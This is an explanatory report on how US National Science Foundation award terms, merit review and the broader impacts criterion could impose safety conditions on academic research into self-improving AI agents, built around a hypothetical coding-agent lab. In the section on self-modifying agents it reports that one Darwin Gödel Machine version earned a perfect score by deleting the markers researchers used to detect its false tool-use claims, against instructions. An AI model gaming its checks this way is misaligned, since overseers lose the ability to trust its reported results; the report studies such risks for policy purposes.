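# What the US National Science Foundation can require of risky AI research: award terms, broader impacts and safety conditions

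## How an NSF grant works, and which AI research is in question

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency that pays for research and does almost none itself. Congress created it in 1950 to "promote the progress of science", and most of its money goes to universities, which spend it on salaries, students and equipment. A university that accepts the money agrees to keep certain accounts, teach its students certain things and report certain events to NSF, which can stop paying if the university does not comply. NSF has long been a main sponsor of academic computing research, and these conditions are among the few ways the federal government can influence how researchers in that field run an experiment that might be dangerous. Since 2025, research on software agents that alter themselves to perform better has made that influence worth examining closely.

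### The agency and its money

NSF is organized into directorates by field, and the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) covers computing. The National Science Board, created with the agency, oversees it, approves its largest awards and sets the criteria for judging proposals. President Trump dismissed the entire board on 24 April 2026 and had not named replacements when CC Daily published *Speak up to protect the National Science Foundation’s ATE program* (2026), an article for community colleges, that May. NSF money reached 1,621 colleges, universities and other institutions in fiscal 2025, according to AIMBE (2026), an association of biomedical engineers, citing NSF's financial report. NSF estimates that about 40,200 graduate students worked on its projects that year.

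Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. It has not yet settled the fiscal 2027 budget. The administration asked for $3.96 billion, a cut of more than half, plus a one-off $900 million for an Antarctic ship, in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). The House bill would provide $7.0 billion, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, a consortium of social science associations. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, reported on 13 November that the Senate's draft would give NSF a modest increase. A stopgap measure funds the agency until 11 December.

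NSF counts $965 million for AI in its fiscal 2025 plan, about 11 percent of its discretionary budget, but warns that this figure may overlap with other topics. For 2027 the administration asked for $655 million, a smaller cut than the one it proposed for NSF as a whole. Several directorates share the AI funding. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the previous year's budget request, lists $342 million of the $636 million spent in fiscal 2024 under the computing directorate (CISE), and more than $70 million each under the engineering, mathematics and physics, and technology directorates.

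NITRD, the program through which federal agencies coordinate computing research, publishes a narrower count. It separates "core" AI research, which has AI as its main subject, from "crosscut" spending, which uses AI in work on something else. NSF is the largest federal funder of core AI research, with $494 million of $1.95 billion for fiscal 2025, or about a quarter, according to Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, is second, at $314 million. NITRD labels these figures as requested amounts and has since issued a supplement for fiscal 2026, so NSF's share is approximate and slightly out of date. The count also leaves out private funding, which is far larger.

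### From proposal to closure

NSF awards most of its research money by competition. It publishes a call for proposals, either a standing one for a whole field or a solicitation on a specific subject, and researchers write proposals in response. The legal applicant is the university. The professor leading the project, called the principal investigator (PI), writes the proposal, but an official authorized to bind the university submits it and certifies that the university will follow NSF's rules. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an AI safety solicitation that the agency has since archived, invited universities to apply "acting on behalf of their faculty members". Applicants had 15 pages to describe the project. NSF returns a proposal without outside review if it lacks a required section.

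A proposal that passes this check goes to experts outside NSF, who write individual reviews or meet as a panel. They judge its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, meaning its potential to benefit society. Their reviews advise a program officer, an NSF scientist who knows the field, who weighs the proposal against others in the same area and recommends whether to fund it. A more senior manager has to agree. Before recommending an award, the program officer may ask the PI questions or request changes to the budget or the plan. This is probably NSF's best chance to get a researcher to redesign an experiment, because the university has no award yet and most proposals are rejected. NSF estimated that it would fund 5,800 of 32,200 research grant proposals in fiscal 2025, or 18 percent. Under the administration's 2027 request, the rate would fall to 7 percent.

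Who should make that decision is in dispute. In 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed rules that would give political appointees authority over research grants across the government. Kovac reported on 1 September, in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*, that Congress had put the change on hold until at least 11 December.

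A program officer can recommend an award, but only a grants officer's signature binds the government. The grants officer works in a separate office on the business side of the agency and checks the budget and the institution before signing. A lab that hires a student because of an encouraging call from a program officer does so at its own risk. The award notice gives the amount, dates and terms, though most of the terms are in other documents that the notice incorporates by reference. The university agrees to all of the terms when it accepts the award.

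After that, NSF learns about the project mainly from what the university sends it, and it does not have to visit the lab during an ordinary three-year grant. The PI files an annual report on what the project did and what changed, due 90 days before the end of the budget period. The program officer reads and approves it. When the award ends, the university has 120 days to file a final report and a short account for the public. NSF then settles the finances and closes the award.

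NSF's grant rules are in its Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide (PAPPG), version 24-1. Since 8 December 2025, a supplement, *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (NSF, 2025), has overridden parts of the PAPPG for new awards. NSF intends to replace the PAPPG with the Guidance on Financial Assistance (GFA), and announced a draft on 24 June 2026 in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (NSF, 2026). The public could comment on the draft until 24 August, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026). The GFA will not bind universities until NSF issues the final version.

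### Grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions

NSF funds most university projects through grants, but it has other ways to pay for research, and they differ in how much say the agency keeps once work begins. A 1977 federal statute distinguishes grants from cooperative agreements. Both transfer money for a public purpose, but an agency uses a grant when it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work and a cooperative agreement when it does.

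NSF's control over a grant consists of the terms it sets at the start and a few later decisions that need its consent, such as a change of PI or of the project's scope. NSF commits the full amount of a standard grant at the outset. It commits the money for a continuing grant in installments, releasing each one only if funds are available and the project is making satisfactory progress, which gives it regular opportunities to withhold funding.

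Under a cooperative agreement, NSF staff stay involved throughout the project. They may approve annual work plans, set milestones and hold on-site reviews. NSF uses these agreements mainly for large projects such as observatories and research centers, where an award can be several hundred million dollars and a yearly report would not be enough oversight.

An "other transaction" is an agreement that is not a purchase contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. The government-wide rules for grants, known as the Uniform Guidance, do not automatically apply to it, so the parties negotiate most of the terms, including how much control NSF has. Agencies tend to use other transactions for technology development. The form would suit NSF's planned Tech Labs, which are full-time research teams with "operational autonomy" that receive money as they reach milestones.

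Any safety precaution NSF wanted in a grant would have to be in the terms at signing, or the university would have to agree to it later. Under a cooperative agreement, NSF staff could ask at every review how the researchers contain their system, and in an other transaction NSF could negotiate a right to halt the work immediately. But small computing projects, which include much academic work on agents, nearly always run on grants. NSF is also changing its mix of awards. On 17 August 2026 it announced 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion and promised both long awards for ambitious work and rapid short-term grants to test ideas. A short grant gives NSF staff less time to notice a problem.

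### Agents that change themselves

An AI agent is a program that uses a model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal over many steps. It can read a file, run a command and use the result to choose its next action, without a person approving each one. A self-improving agent also changes itself to perform better and keeps the change for next time. It is most useful to sort this research by what the system changes, because that determines how far its behavior can shift and whether a person can inspect the change.

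The mildest form changes the written instructions and tools that surround the model. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a "playbook" of strategies to consult while it worked. The model attempted a task, reviewed the attempt, and then added or amended entries in the playbook. This beat strong existing methods by about 10 percent on agent benchmarks. The underlying model stayed the same, and anyone could read or delete what the system had written in the playbook.

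Other systems rewrite their own program code. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent. In each round, the software picked an agent from an archive, had it change its own code after studying its past failures, tested the result on programming problems and stored the new version if it still worked. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying language model stayed fixed here too. In a separate test, the researchers asked the system to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had not used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims, although they had told it not to. They caught this because they had kept a record of every version.

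The deepest changes are to training data and weights. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model behaves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model read a passage, write its own study material from it and train on that material. A reward signal favored material that helped the updated model answer questions, and accuracy on questions about passages it could no longer see rose from 33 to 47 percent. Each update followed a loop the researchers had written, so this is closer to a component of a self-improving agent than to a complete one. Changes of this kind are the hardest to audit because nobody can read altered weights the way a programmer reads altered code.

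The definition excludes work in which a person decides what to change, for example when a researcher uses a coding assistant to write the next version of a program and installs it by hand.

People who consider the research risky argue that a process that keeps whatever scores best may remove its own safeguards, and that a system that gets better at improving itself could outpace the people supervising it. Others regard it as ordinary computer science because programs have searched for better programs against a test score for decades, and most academic versions build software around a fixed commercial model without being able to improve the model's underlying abilities.

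NSF's published AI budget tables have no separate line for such agents, but its plans could easily include them. NSF lists autonomous systems among its AI research priorities for 2027, alongside the interpretability and control of AI. On 8 October 2026 NSF announced programs to "harness super intelligence to accelerate discovery". By then, a label in its website menu had changed from "Artificial Intelligence", as it read in August, to "Super Intelligence".

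### A hypothetical proposal

Suppose a computer science lab at a research university asks NSF for $600,000 over three years to build a coding agent that improves itself. That is close to the average NSF research grant in fiscal 2025, which paid an estimated $192,400 a year for three years, or about $577,000 in all.

Every evening a doctoral student starts the agent on the campus cluster, a set of powerful computers shared by many departments. Overnight the agent works through a list of programming problems, studies the ones it failed, rewrites parts of its own program and tests the new version, keeping it if the score goes up. It has internet access because it calls a commercial language model and downloads software packages. Unless someone restricts the connection, it can also reach anything else the cluster can reach. In the morning the student finds a score and a program that differs from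 the one she started. The agent changes its own code but not the model's weights, so it most closely resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine.

If NSF funds the project, it will most likely use a standard grant. The university will be the recipient and the professor the PI. The first annual report will be due about nine months after the start date, and by then the agent could have run on about 270 nights.

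## What an award obliges a university to do

Under NSF rules, the university in the hypothetical coding-agent project would normally accept its award the first time it drew on the money. Doing so would commit the university to every document in the award, including some the professor may never have read.

### The documents that make up an award

NSF lists six parts of an award. The first is the award notice, including any special conditions NSF has written for the project and any later amendments. The others are standard federal data about the award, a budget divided into cost categories, the general conditions, the proposal, and anything else the notice cites, such as the solicitation the university answered. The general conditions are NSF's standard terms for ordinary grants, published on its website.

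A document can bind a university without being attached to the award notice. Through what lawyers call incorporation by reference, a document named in a contract becomes part of that contract. Much of NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* (PAPPG, 2024) gets its force this way. Under its terms, a section becomes an award requirement when the general conditions or the notice refers to it. The Uniform Guidance prevails if it conflicts with the PAPPG, and it also applies wherever NSF's own documents are silent. Because NSF implements the Uniform Guidance through the PAPPG and its award conditions, it can usually change its terms by publishing new ones, without writing a regulation.

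These terms bind other organizations only if the university passes them on. *Award Administration*, the PAPPG chapter on running a project, requires a university to get NSF's permission before it hands part of the research to another organization, and the award conditions specify which terms pass to that organization. The university needs no such permission to buy commercially available supplies or general support services. Access to the language model inside the agent is probably a service of this kind, so NSF's terms would not bind the company that sells it. If the professor takes the grant to another university, any special conditions normally move with it.

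### When a promise in the proposal binds

Suppose the proposal states that the agent will run in an isolated environment and connect to the internet only through a proxy, a relay computer that records each request and allows connections to two approved sites. Once NSF makes the award, that sentence is part of the agreement. A program officer worried about the agent could therefore make a precaution binding without any new rule, by asking the professor to add it to the proposal before recommending the award. An assurance given over the phone or by email would not be binding unless the award notice referred to it.

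The promise is weaker than it looks because NSF controls some changes of plan much more tightly than others. A university needs NSF's prior approval to change a project's objectives or scope. For a significant change in methods or procedures, the professor only has to notify NSF and the appropriate university officials. NSF allows this because, in its words, researchers "should feel free to pursue interesting and important leads". Requiring approval before they try a better technique would slow ordinary science for little benefit.

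Six months into the project, the proxy is slowing the overnight runs, and the student gives the agent an open connection. The objective is still to build a coding agent that improves itself, so the university could reasonably call this a change of method. The professor must report the change if it is significant, but is also the first person to judge whether it is. The report is one of the few notices to NSF that a university official does not have to sign. NSF could object after reading it, but the lab would not have to wait for a reply.

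Moving the agent from an isolated machine to the shared cluster would raise the same problem, because changes to the facilities described in the proposal need approval only if they amount to a change in objectives or scope.

NSF is stricter about changes in staffing. If a professor plans to leave the project for more than three months and then return, the university must get NSF's approval for how the project will be overseen in the meantime, and should ask at least 30 days before the departure. It must also ask before the professor cuts the time committed to the project by a quarter or more, or before it adds a co-leader. NSF can refuse any of these requests, but it has no equivalent veto over the removal of a software barrier.

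Careful drafting would close much of this gap. If the proposal made containment one of the project's objectives, dropping it would change the objectives and need approval. The proposal could, for example, promise to show that an agent can improve while confined to an isolated environment. NSF could also make the precaution a special condition in the award notice. The lab could then no longer treat the precaution as a choice of method, and only an amendment from NSF's grants office would remove it. A general promise to follow best practice in AI safety would achieve little, since nobody could show that the lab had broken it.

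The university may be better placed than NSF to notice when researchers break a promise made in their proposal. NSF expects recipients to review spending and other actions that affect an award and to confirm that they are consistent with its terms. NSF staff may also visit at any reasonable time to examine a project's accomplishments and the university's management controls. But a campus research office that checks purchases and payroll has no particular reason to look at firewall settings, and an NSF visitor would need to know which promise in the proposal to check.

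### Duties about how research is done

NSF makes the university fully responsible for the conduct of the project. It also sets more detailed duties on particular subjects, but most of these protect something other than the people and computers an autonomous agent might affect.

Research on people has the most developed system of review. A university review board has to approve a study of human subjects or declare it exempt. Federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information, through contact with that person or from identifiable private records. A study of an agent that rewrites its own code and takes a programming test has no human subject. The board would have a role if the researchers asked volunteers to work with the agent or trained it on identifiable private messages. It would consider the risks to those people, but federal rules direct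 boards to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, so the question of where self-improving agents might lead would be outside its remit.

The animal rules cover live vertebrates. The rules for hazardous biology cover hazards such as pathogens, toxins and engineered genetic material, so a project in which an AI agent helped design a virus could fall under them because of the virus. Export control law restricts the transfer of certain technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals, and largely exempts research that a university intends to publish. It governs who receives an agent's code but requires no precautions from the people who run it.

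NSF tightened its research security rules in December 2025, mainly to prevent foreign governments from exploiting US research. NSF may now assess a project's security risk, and universities must keep supporting documents on its senior people. Those people must also take training that includes cybersecurity, according to the University of Utah's *NSF Releases Supplement 1 (NSF 26-200) and Supplement 2 (NSF 26-202)*. The training might well lead a professor to configure a computing cluster more carefully, but the rules address intrusion by outsiders rather than the risk that an AI agent escapes.

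NSF defines research misconduct as fabricating or falsifying results, or plagiarism, and since 8 December 2025 the definition has included misconduct that a person commits through "artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools". This could matter for self-improving agents, since the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment produced an agent whose output described tool use that had not happened. If the student in the hypothetical lab published a score she knew the agent had faked, she would be falsifying a result. An honest mistake is not misconduct, and neither is an experiment that recklessly puts other people's computers at risk, provided the researchers report it truthfully.

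A change to NSF's data rules might discourage caution. Recipients must now share all the data behind an NSF-funded publication when it appears, and must justify any exception in the project's data plan. If reviewers in the field regard the archive of agent versions as data, a lab that thought one version too dangerous to release would have to justify withholding it in that plan.

Since OMB revised the Uniform Guidance in 2024, it has required award recipients to take reasonable cybersecurity measures to safeguard information. A university that failed to keep an AI agent out of student records would have trouble showing that it had taken such measures. The duty covers information the university holds, so it would be much harder to apply if the agent attacked someone else's server.

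The professor might also have to tell NSF about an agent that broke out of its environment. Professors must notify NSF of problems that will materially affect a project's objectives or schedule, but an escape that the student stopped by lunchtime might affect neither. NSF also says it "should be informed of any events of unusual interest" during a project. An escape is plainly such an event, but NSF does not define the phrase or set a deadline for reporting. By contrast, NSF specifically requires a university to report a finding that a project leader committed sexual harassment, and can then remove that person from the award.

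None of these duties specifically covers autonomous agents. The university's own policies could fill part of the gap, because NSF lets researchers choose their methods only within those policies. A campus rule against unsupervised agents on the shared cluster would apply to the professor even though NSF has no such rule.

### Conditions for one university or one project

An agency can also tighten the terms for a single recipient. Under section 200.208 of the Uniform Guidance, it can require more detailed financial reports, closer monitoring, or additional prior approvals, or withhold permission to start the next phase until it has evidence of acceptable performance. It can also reimburse the recipient's costs instead of paying in advance, or require the recipient to get technical or management help.

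Several of these conditions would suit a risky experiment. NSF could require approval before the lab allowed its agent to change model weights, or hold back the second phase until the lab had tested its containment. But the regulation ties such conditions to the recipient's reliability. The agency is supposed to consider the recipient's record in government databases, its compliance history, its finances and its ability to meet the award's performance goals. On these grounds, NSF has little reason to impose conditions on a large research university with clean audits, even if one of its experiments is very unusual.

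The conditions are also meant to be temporary. The agency has to explain why it imposed them, what the recipient must do to have them removed and how to ask for reconsideration, and it has to lift them promptly once the recipient has fixed the problem. OpenGrants' *Managing the Award*, a commercial guide for grant recipients, likewise describes them as removable and as a sign that an agency has found a risk. Unlike a problem with a university's accounting system, which can be repaired, the hazard of a self-modifying program lasts as long as the experiment does.

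A special condition in the award notice is a better fit, since NSF can write it for the project without judging the university to be unreliable. A later section covers the limits that federal law puts on such conditions.

NSF routinely does this kind of tailoring in cooperative agreements. It attaches one set of financial and administrative terms and another set of programmatic terms, which cover the work itself. NSF can make each new installment of money depend on milestones or other requirements in the agreement. If one milestone were a containment test, a team that failed it could lose the next installment. A university can extend the end date of an ordinary grant once, by up to 12 months, if it gives NSF ten days' notice and a reason, but it cannot do this under a cooperative agreement.

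NSF can go further in its X-Labs Initiative, which pays full-time research teams through other transactions, much as the agency planned for its Tech Labs. The PAPPG does not apply to other transactions. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, described the terms of a call for AI that works in physical systems such as robots, with proposals due on 7 January 2027. Teams will receive up to $1.5 million for Phase 0, which lasts nine to 12 months and includes a "Go/No Go" selection in which NSF decides which teams may continue. Those that continue can receive up to $50 million a year for another two to three years. NSF makes every payment depend on documented progress and on exit criteria, which are results that it can verify before a team moves on.

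An exit criterion could as easily be a safety result as a technical one. For example, NSF could refuse to pay for a larger system until the team had shown that an operator could reliably stop the smaller one. Such a criterion would be relevant because the call covers systems that learn in the physical world, and swarms of them. It excludes programs that only use a language model to control off-the-shelf robots. But ExecutiveGov did not report any safety criterion among the terms. The PAPPG's duties don't apply automatically to X-Labs agreements, so NSF has to negotiate any misconduct rule or duty to report unusual events.

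The Phase 0 payment alone is two and a half times the hypothetical lab's entire grant. NSF therefore has its strongest tools where it spends the most per team, while a professor with one student and a standard grant is bound by the general conditions and any commitments in the proposal.

### The rulebook at the end of 2026

The rules above come from a guide NSF has been trying to replace since late 2024. The dates in the table come from NSF notices, the University of Utah's timeline and a letter that FASEB (2026), a federation of 21 biological research societies, sent to NSF on 24 November.

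| Document | Published | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PAPPG 24-1 | 22 January 2024 | In force for proposals due since 20 May 2024, as amended by the supplements |
| Draft PAPPG 26-1 | 12 December 2024, for comment | Never issued; NSF deferred it in December 2025 |
| Supplement 1 | 8 December 2025 | In force for awards made since that day |
| Supplement 2 | 22 January 2026 | In force for awards made since that day |
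| First GFA draft | 24 June 2026, for comment until 24 August | Superseded by the October draft |
| Revised GFA draft, version 27-1 | 28 October 2026, for comment until 27 November | Draft, not binding |

Supplement 1 contains the misconduct, data sharing and research security changes described above, and a ban on using NSF money for drones from certain foreign makers. Supplement 2 is narrower and deals mainly with project reports and public access to publications. According to the University of Utah's summary, NSF ended the 12-month delay before papers become free to read.

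The first GFA draft would have given NSF more discretion over its awards. Cobb (2026) reported in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* that grants officers would carry out a risk-based review before each award, and that NSF could more readily replace a project's leader or cut its funding, including when the agency's priorities changed. The draft would also have changed the rules on dangerous biological research and security reviews of proposals. According to University of Michigan (2026), it would have abolished a shortcut that let successful researchers seek a renewal based on past results. They would instead have had to use the standard process, in which reviewers and program officers could raise questions about the next stage of the work.

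NSF received more than 3,000 comments and softened several of these changes. According to FASEB, the October version no longer lists a change of priorities as a reason to end an award. It also lists what NSF will consider before replacing a project leader, including findings of harassment, the safety and security of personnel, and the continuity of the research. "Safety" here refers to the people on the project, so it would not clearly cover a lab whose agent had damaged another organization's computers. Neither Cobb's summary of the June draft nor FASEB's letter on the October version mentions a provision on autonomous AI.

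FASEB also pointed out that the GFA cites sections of the Uniform Guidance without specifying which version. If OMB later rewrites those sections, the new text could apply to NSF awards without NSF asking anyone for comment, which could matter more than any single clause. FASEB wants NSF to specify the version or promise a comment period. The same mechanism would let OMB apply a government-wide safety rule to NSF awards without a new GFA, by putting the rule in the cited sections.

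### How long a change of terms takes

The time NSF needs to change its terms varies widely by route, and a new edition of the guide takes the longest. In December 2024, NSF published a draft of its *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2024), which it expected to take effect in October 2025. Then an August 2025 executive order called for OMB to rewrite the Uniform Guidance, and NSF postponed its edition so that the two would match. According to a July 2026 presentation (NSF, 2026), NSF used the postponed text as the starting point for the GFA, which it aims to issue in early to mid fiscal 2027, roughly between late 2026 and the spring of 2027. On that schedule, some of the provisions will have spent two years or more in draft.

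Part of that delay was specific to the period. NSF based parts of the June draft on rules that OMB had only proposed, and removed them in October. By then the stopgap law had put OMB's proposal and any substantially similar rule on hold, as The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) noted. The public also took far more interest than usual. NSF received only 54 comments when it revised the guide in 2014, after OMB created the Uniform Guidance.

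Other changes have gone faster. OMB published its last major revision of the Uniform Guidance on 22 April 2024, and NSF's new conditions applied to awards made from 1 October, a little over five months later. NSF announced the research security rules on 10 July 2025, and they took effect nearly five months later, on 2 December, according to the University of Utah. Supplement 1 took effect on the day NSF issued it, though NSF had sought comment on many of its provisions almost a year earlier.

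The Paperwork Reduction Act accounts for much of the minimum. A federal agency that wants the same information from ten or more people or organizations generally needs OMB's approval first. It must invite comments for 60 days, then for another 30 when it sends the request to OMB. Approval lasts at most three years, so NSF reopens the whole guide on that cycle. The current approval expired on 30 November 2026, although an agency that has applied in time may generally keep collecting the information while OMB considers the renewal.

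NSF could probably add an instruction to run self-improving agents in an isolated environment to its general conditions without OMB's approval, because the instruction collects no information. A duty to keep logs or report incidents would count as a collection of information if it applied to ten or more recipients, so NSF would need OMB's approval and would have to estimate the work involved. NSF receives about 43,000 proposals a year and estimates that each takes 120 hours to prepare. A safety statement that took two hours to write would add 86,000 hours a year if every proposal needed one, and far less if only projects on self-improving agents did. For a single grant, NSF could require logs and incident reports in the award notice without seeking OMB's approval for a new form.

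In an emergency, OMB can quickly approve a collection for up to 180 days. Based on this record, a reasonable estimate for an ordinary addition to the terms is five months to a year. A condition that missed the GFA might otherwise wait for the next full revision, around 2029 or 2030.

New terms would take even longer to reach existing projects. According to the University of Utah, both supplements apply to awards made on or after their effective dates, and also to amendments. A lab that asked for extra money would therefore come under the new rules when NSF amended its grant. Without an amendment, it could finish a three-year standard grant on its original terms. A one-time extension would not change that, because NSF does not issue an amendment for it.

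## The broader impacts criterion: what it asks and what it leaves out

Award terms apply to a university only after its proposal has passed merit review. Only one of the two merit review criteria, broader impacts, is mainly about a project's effects on society, so a reviewer who thought an experiment was dangerous would naturally look there for grounds to object.

### Origin and present wording

NSF had one merit review criterion in 1951, five in 1967, eleven in 1974 and four in 1981, according to the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026). Under the 1981 criteria, reviewers judged the researchers' competence, the intrinsic merit of the work, its usefulness beyond the research itself, and its effect on the country's scientific workforce and facilities.

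In 1996 a task force of Board members and NSF staff proposed cutting the four criteria to two. NSF's *Proposed Data Collection* (1996), a notice inviting public comment, gives two reasons. Reviewers often ignored the criteria on usefulness and workforce, and since the end of the Cold War NSF had a greater need to "document the returns to society" from its spending. Excellent science would still be necessary for an award but no longer enough. The task force wanted reviewers to consider, among other things, a project's "potential impact on meeting societal needs". NSF adopted the broader impacts criterion in 1997.

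Scientists and engineers often saw the broader impacts criterion as an "onerous burden", according to *Science: For Science’s or Society’s Sake?* (2012), an essay defending it. When the Board reconsidered the merit review criteria, more than 5,100 people responded to its request for input, the American Institute of Physics reported in *National Science Board Requests Comments on Draft NSF Merit Review Criteria* (2011). The Board approved revisions in December 2011. *NSF Tweaks Its Merit Review Rules* (2012), a news report in the journal Science, called them subtle but potentially important.

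The current wording dates from that revision. The PAPPG defines broader impacts as a project's "potential to benefit society" and to contribute to "specific, desired societal outcomes". Reviewers consider the same five questions for both criteria:

1. What is the project's potential to advance knowledge (for intellectual merit), and to benefit society or advance desired societal outcomes (for broader impacts)?
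2. How far do the proposed activities explore creative, original or potentially transformative ideas?
3. Is the plan well reasoned, well organized and based on a sound rationale, and does it include a way to assess success?
4. How well qualified are the people or the organization to do the work?
5. Do the researchers have adequate resources?

NSF's *Broader Impacts*, a page of advice for applicants, gives examples of desired outcomes, including a globally competitive workforce in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), partnerships between universities and industry, improved national security, and better research infrastructure. The PAPPG allows applicants to propose others. Every full research proposal needs a section headed "Broader Impacts", in which applicants usually describe some mix of possible uses for their results and activities such as training students or running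 workshops for teachers.

### The goals Congress wrote into law

Congress made the criterion a legal requirement in the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which became law on 4 January 2011. It listed eight goals, then replaced them in 2017 with the seven now in section 1862p–14 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code:

1. economic competitiveness
2. the health and welfare of the American public
3. the national defense
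4. partnerships between universities and industry
5. a competitive STEM workforce, through better education
6. public scientific literacy and engagement
7. participation in STEM by women and underrepresented groups

The 2017 revision changed the criterion in ways that matter for risky research. Congress added the health and welfare of the public to the list of goals and replaced "increased national security" with support for the national defense. It also relaxed the criterion's purpose. The 2011 law told NSF to apply the criterion "to achieve" the goals, but NSF now applies it to "identify and demonstrate project support" of them. A proposal can meet that standard by showing a plausible connection to one goal.

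A later provision, section 19051, is also titled "Broader impacts" but contains no list of goals. In 2022, Congress used it to tell NSF to hire an independent organization to assess how the agency applies the criterion, according to the U.S. Code's *Broader impacts*. Congress also told NSF to pay for training, shared examples of good practice, and tools for "evaluating and documenting societal impacts of research", as reproduced in FindLaw's *Broader impacts*. Such a tool could record damage as well as benefits, though Congress did not ask for that.

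### Whether a reviewer may count harm

The five questions, NSF's examples and the statutory goals don't mention harm, risk or misuse. Applicants have to explain what good could come of their work, and a professor who plans to run a self-modifying agent overnight can do that fully without mentioning what might go wrong. In a separate 2022 provision, Congress told NSF to take societal risk into account.

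There is still a good argument that reviewers may consider harm under the existing text, which asks about a project's potential to "benefit society". Suppose an AI agent could save hospitals money by repairing their software, but might also spread to their networks and shut them down. A reviewer who counted only the savings would overstate the project's potential to benefit society. On this reading, the criterion requires an estimate of benefit net of harm.

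The statutory goals support the same reading, since a project that endangers the public works against the public's health and welfare. According to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* (2026), NSF also had a rule that let it return proposals without review over credible national security concerns, although the June 2026 draft of the GFA would have removed it.

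The question about the plan gives reviewers a stronger basis for an objection because they can answer it without predicting the project's effects on society. If a plan gives an unsupervised program open internet access and makes no one responsible for stopping the program, a reviewer can fairly say that the plan is not well reasoned. Reviewers apply this question to both criteria, so the objection also counts against the project's intellectual merit.

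The argument for counting possible harms under this criterion has weaknesses. "Potential" and "desired" both suggest benefits, and Congress listed only outcomes it wanted more of. Almost any advance in computing could help a criminal, so marking down every project with a conceivable misuse would leave little to fund. Reviewers are experts in the proposal's field, and few can estimate the chance that a coding agent will damage a hospital. However, NSF's criteria, unlike the federal rules for human-subjects boards, do not forbid reviewers to consider such risks.

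The text therefore allows reviewers to weigh harm but doesn't require them to. Whether NSF hears about a danger depends on which experts it asks and whether one of them thinks to mention it.

### What the researcher owes after the award

Once NSF makes an award, the PI is accountable under the PAPPG for carrying out the broader impacts activities in the proposal. NSF expects each project to have clear goals, specific descriptions of the activities and a plan to document what they produce. But it may judge the benefits of these activities across many projects at once. NSF adopted this approach because the effect of one small activity is usually too slight to measure. In *How We Make Funding Decisions*, NSF expects projects "in the aggregate" to contribute to society.

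Suppose the hypothetical lab promises a summer workshop on AI for 20 high school teachers. It has to hold the workshop and report it to NSF, but it does not have to show that the teachers' students learned anything. If the proposal also predicts that the agent will make software more secure, nobody will check that prediction at the end of the grant. The lab still has to hold the workshop regardless of what the agent does to other people's computers.

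The PI has another reason to keep such promises, because researchers who apply to NSF again must describe the results of recent NSF awards, with broader impacts under a separate heading. A reviewer of the next proposal can see that the workshop took place, but the PI writes the account and decides whether to mention an accident.

These rules give a lab another way to make a safety promise binding. As one of its broader impacts activities, it could offer to publish a tested method for confining self-improving agents, along with a log of every attempt the agents made to get around it. This would count as a benefit because other researchers could use both. The lab would then owe NSF the method and the log, just as it would owe the workshop, and a reader could easily check whether they existed.

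### How reviewers and NSF staff have used it

Before 1997, NSF used four different review criteria. Two of them, usefulness and effect on the scientific workforce, cover much of what NSF now calls broader impacts. In a 1991 survey for NSF, 98 percent of a cross-section of reviewers rated intrinsic merit "extremely important" and 94 percent said the same of the researchers' competence, compared with 56 percent for usefulness and 26 percent for effect on the workforce. Fewer than half the reviewers said they usually commented on all four criteria, and as many as 20 percent said they ignored the criteria altogether.

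NSF found the same pattern in 1995 when it surveyed program officers in 35 divisions. Almost none had trouble getting useful comments on competence or merit, but 31 percent had trouble getting them on usefulness and 46 percent on workforce. NSF staff also read a small, informal sample of reviews. Nearly every reviewer discussed competence, about 40 percent discussed usefulness, and about a third discussed workforce, which fit what reviewers had said about themselves.

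Merging the two neglected criteria into one did not fix the problem. In a Federal Register notice of February 2024, NSF acknowledged that applicants and reviewers might still be unclear about broader impacts. The National Science Board (2025) surveyed NSF staff as part of a three-year study of merit review. Sixty-one percent of respondents said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34 percent weighted the two criteria equally and 5 percent favored broader impacts. Ninety-six percent thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53 percent thought so of broader impacts.

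The samples were modest, with 204 people answering one of these questions and 232 the other, and staff who care about merit review may have been more likely to respond. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the respondents decide what to recommend. The published figures don't include how often reviewers raised harm. But a reviewer who raises it under broader impacts is using the criterion that staff find less clear and usually give less weight.

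### The April 2025 statement of priorities

On 18 April 2025, NSF changed how it judged broader impacts without rewriting the criterion. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that efforts to widen participation in science "must aim to create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and should not favor some groups over others. In the accompanying questions and answers, NSF (2025) told researchers to give priority to the first six statutory goals. They could still pursue the seventh, participation by women and underrepresented groups, but any outreach or recruitment had to be open to everyone. NSF attributed this order to the 2010 act, although the numbering matches the list as Congress rewrote it in 2017, and the original list put increased participation third.

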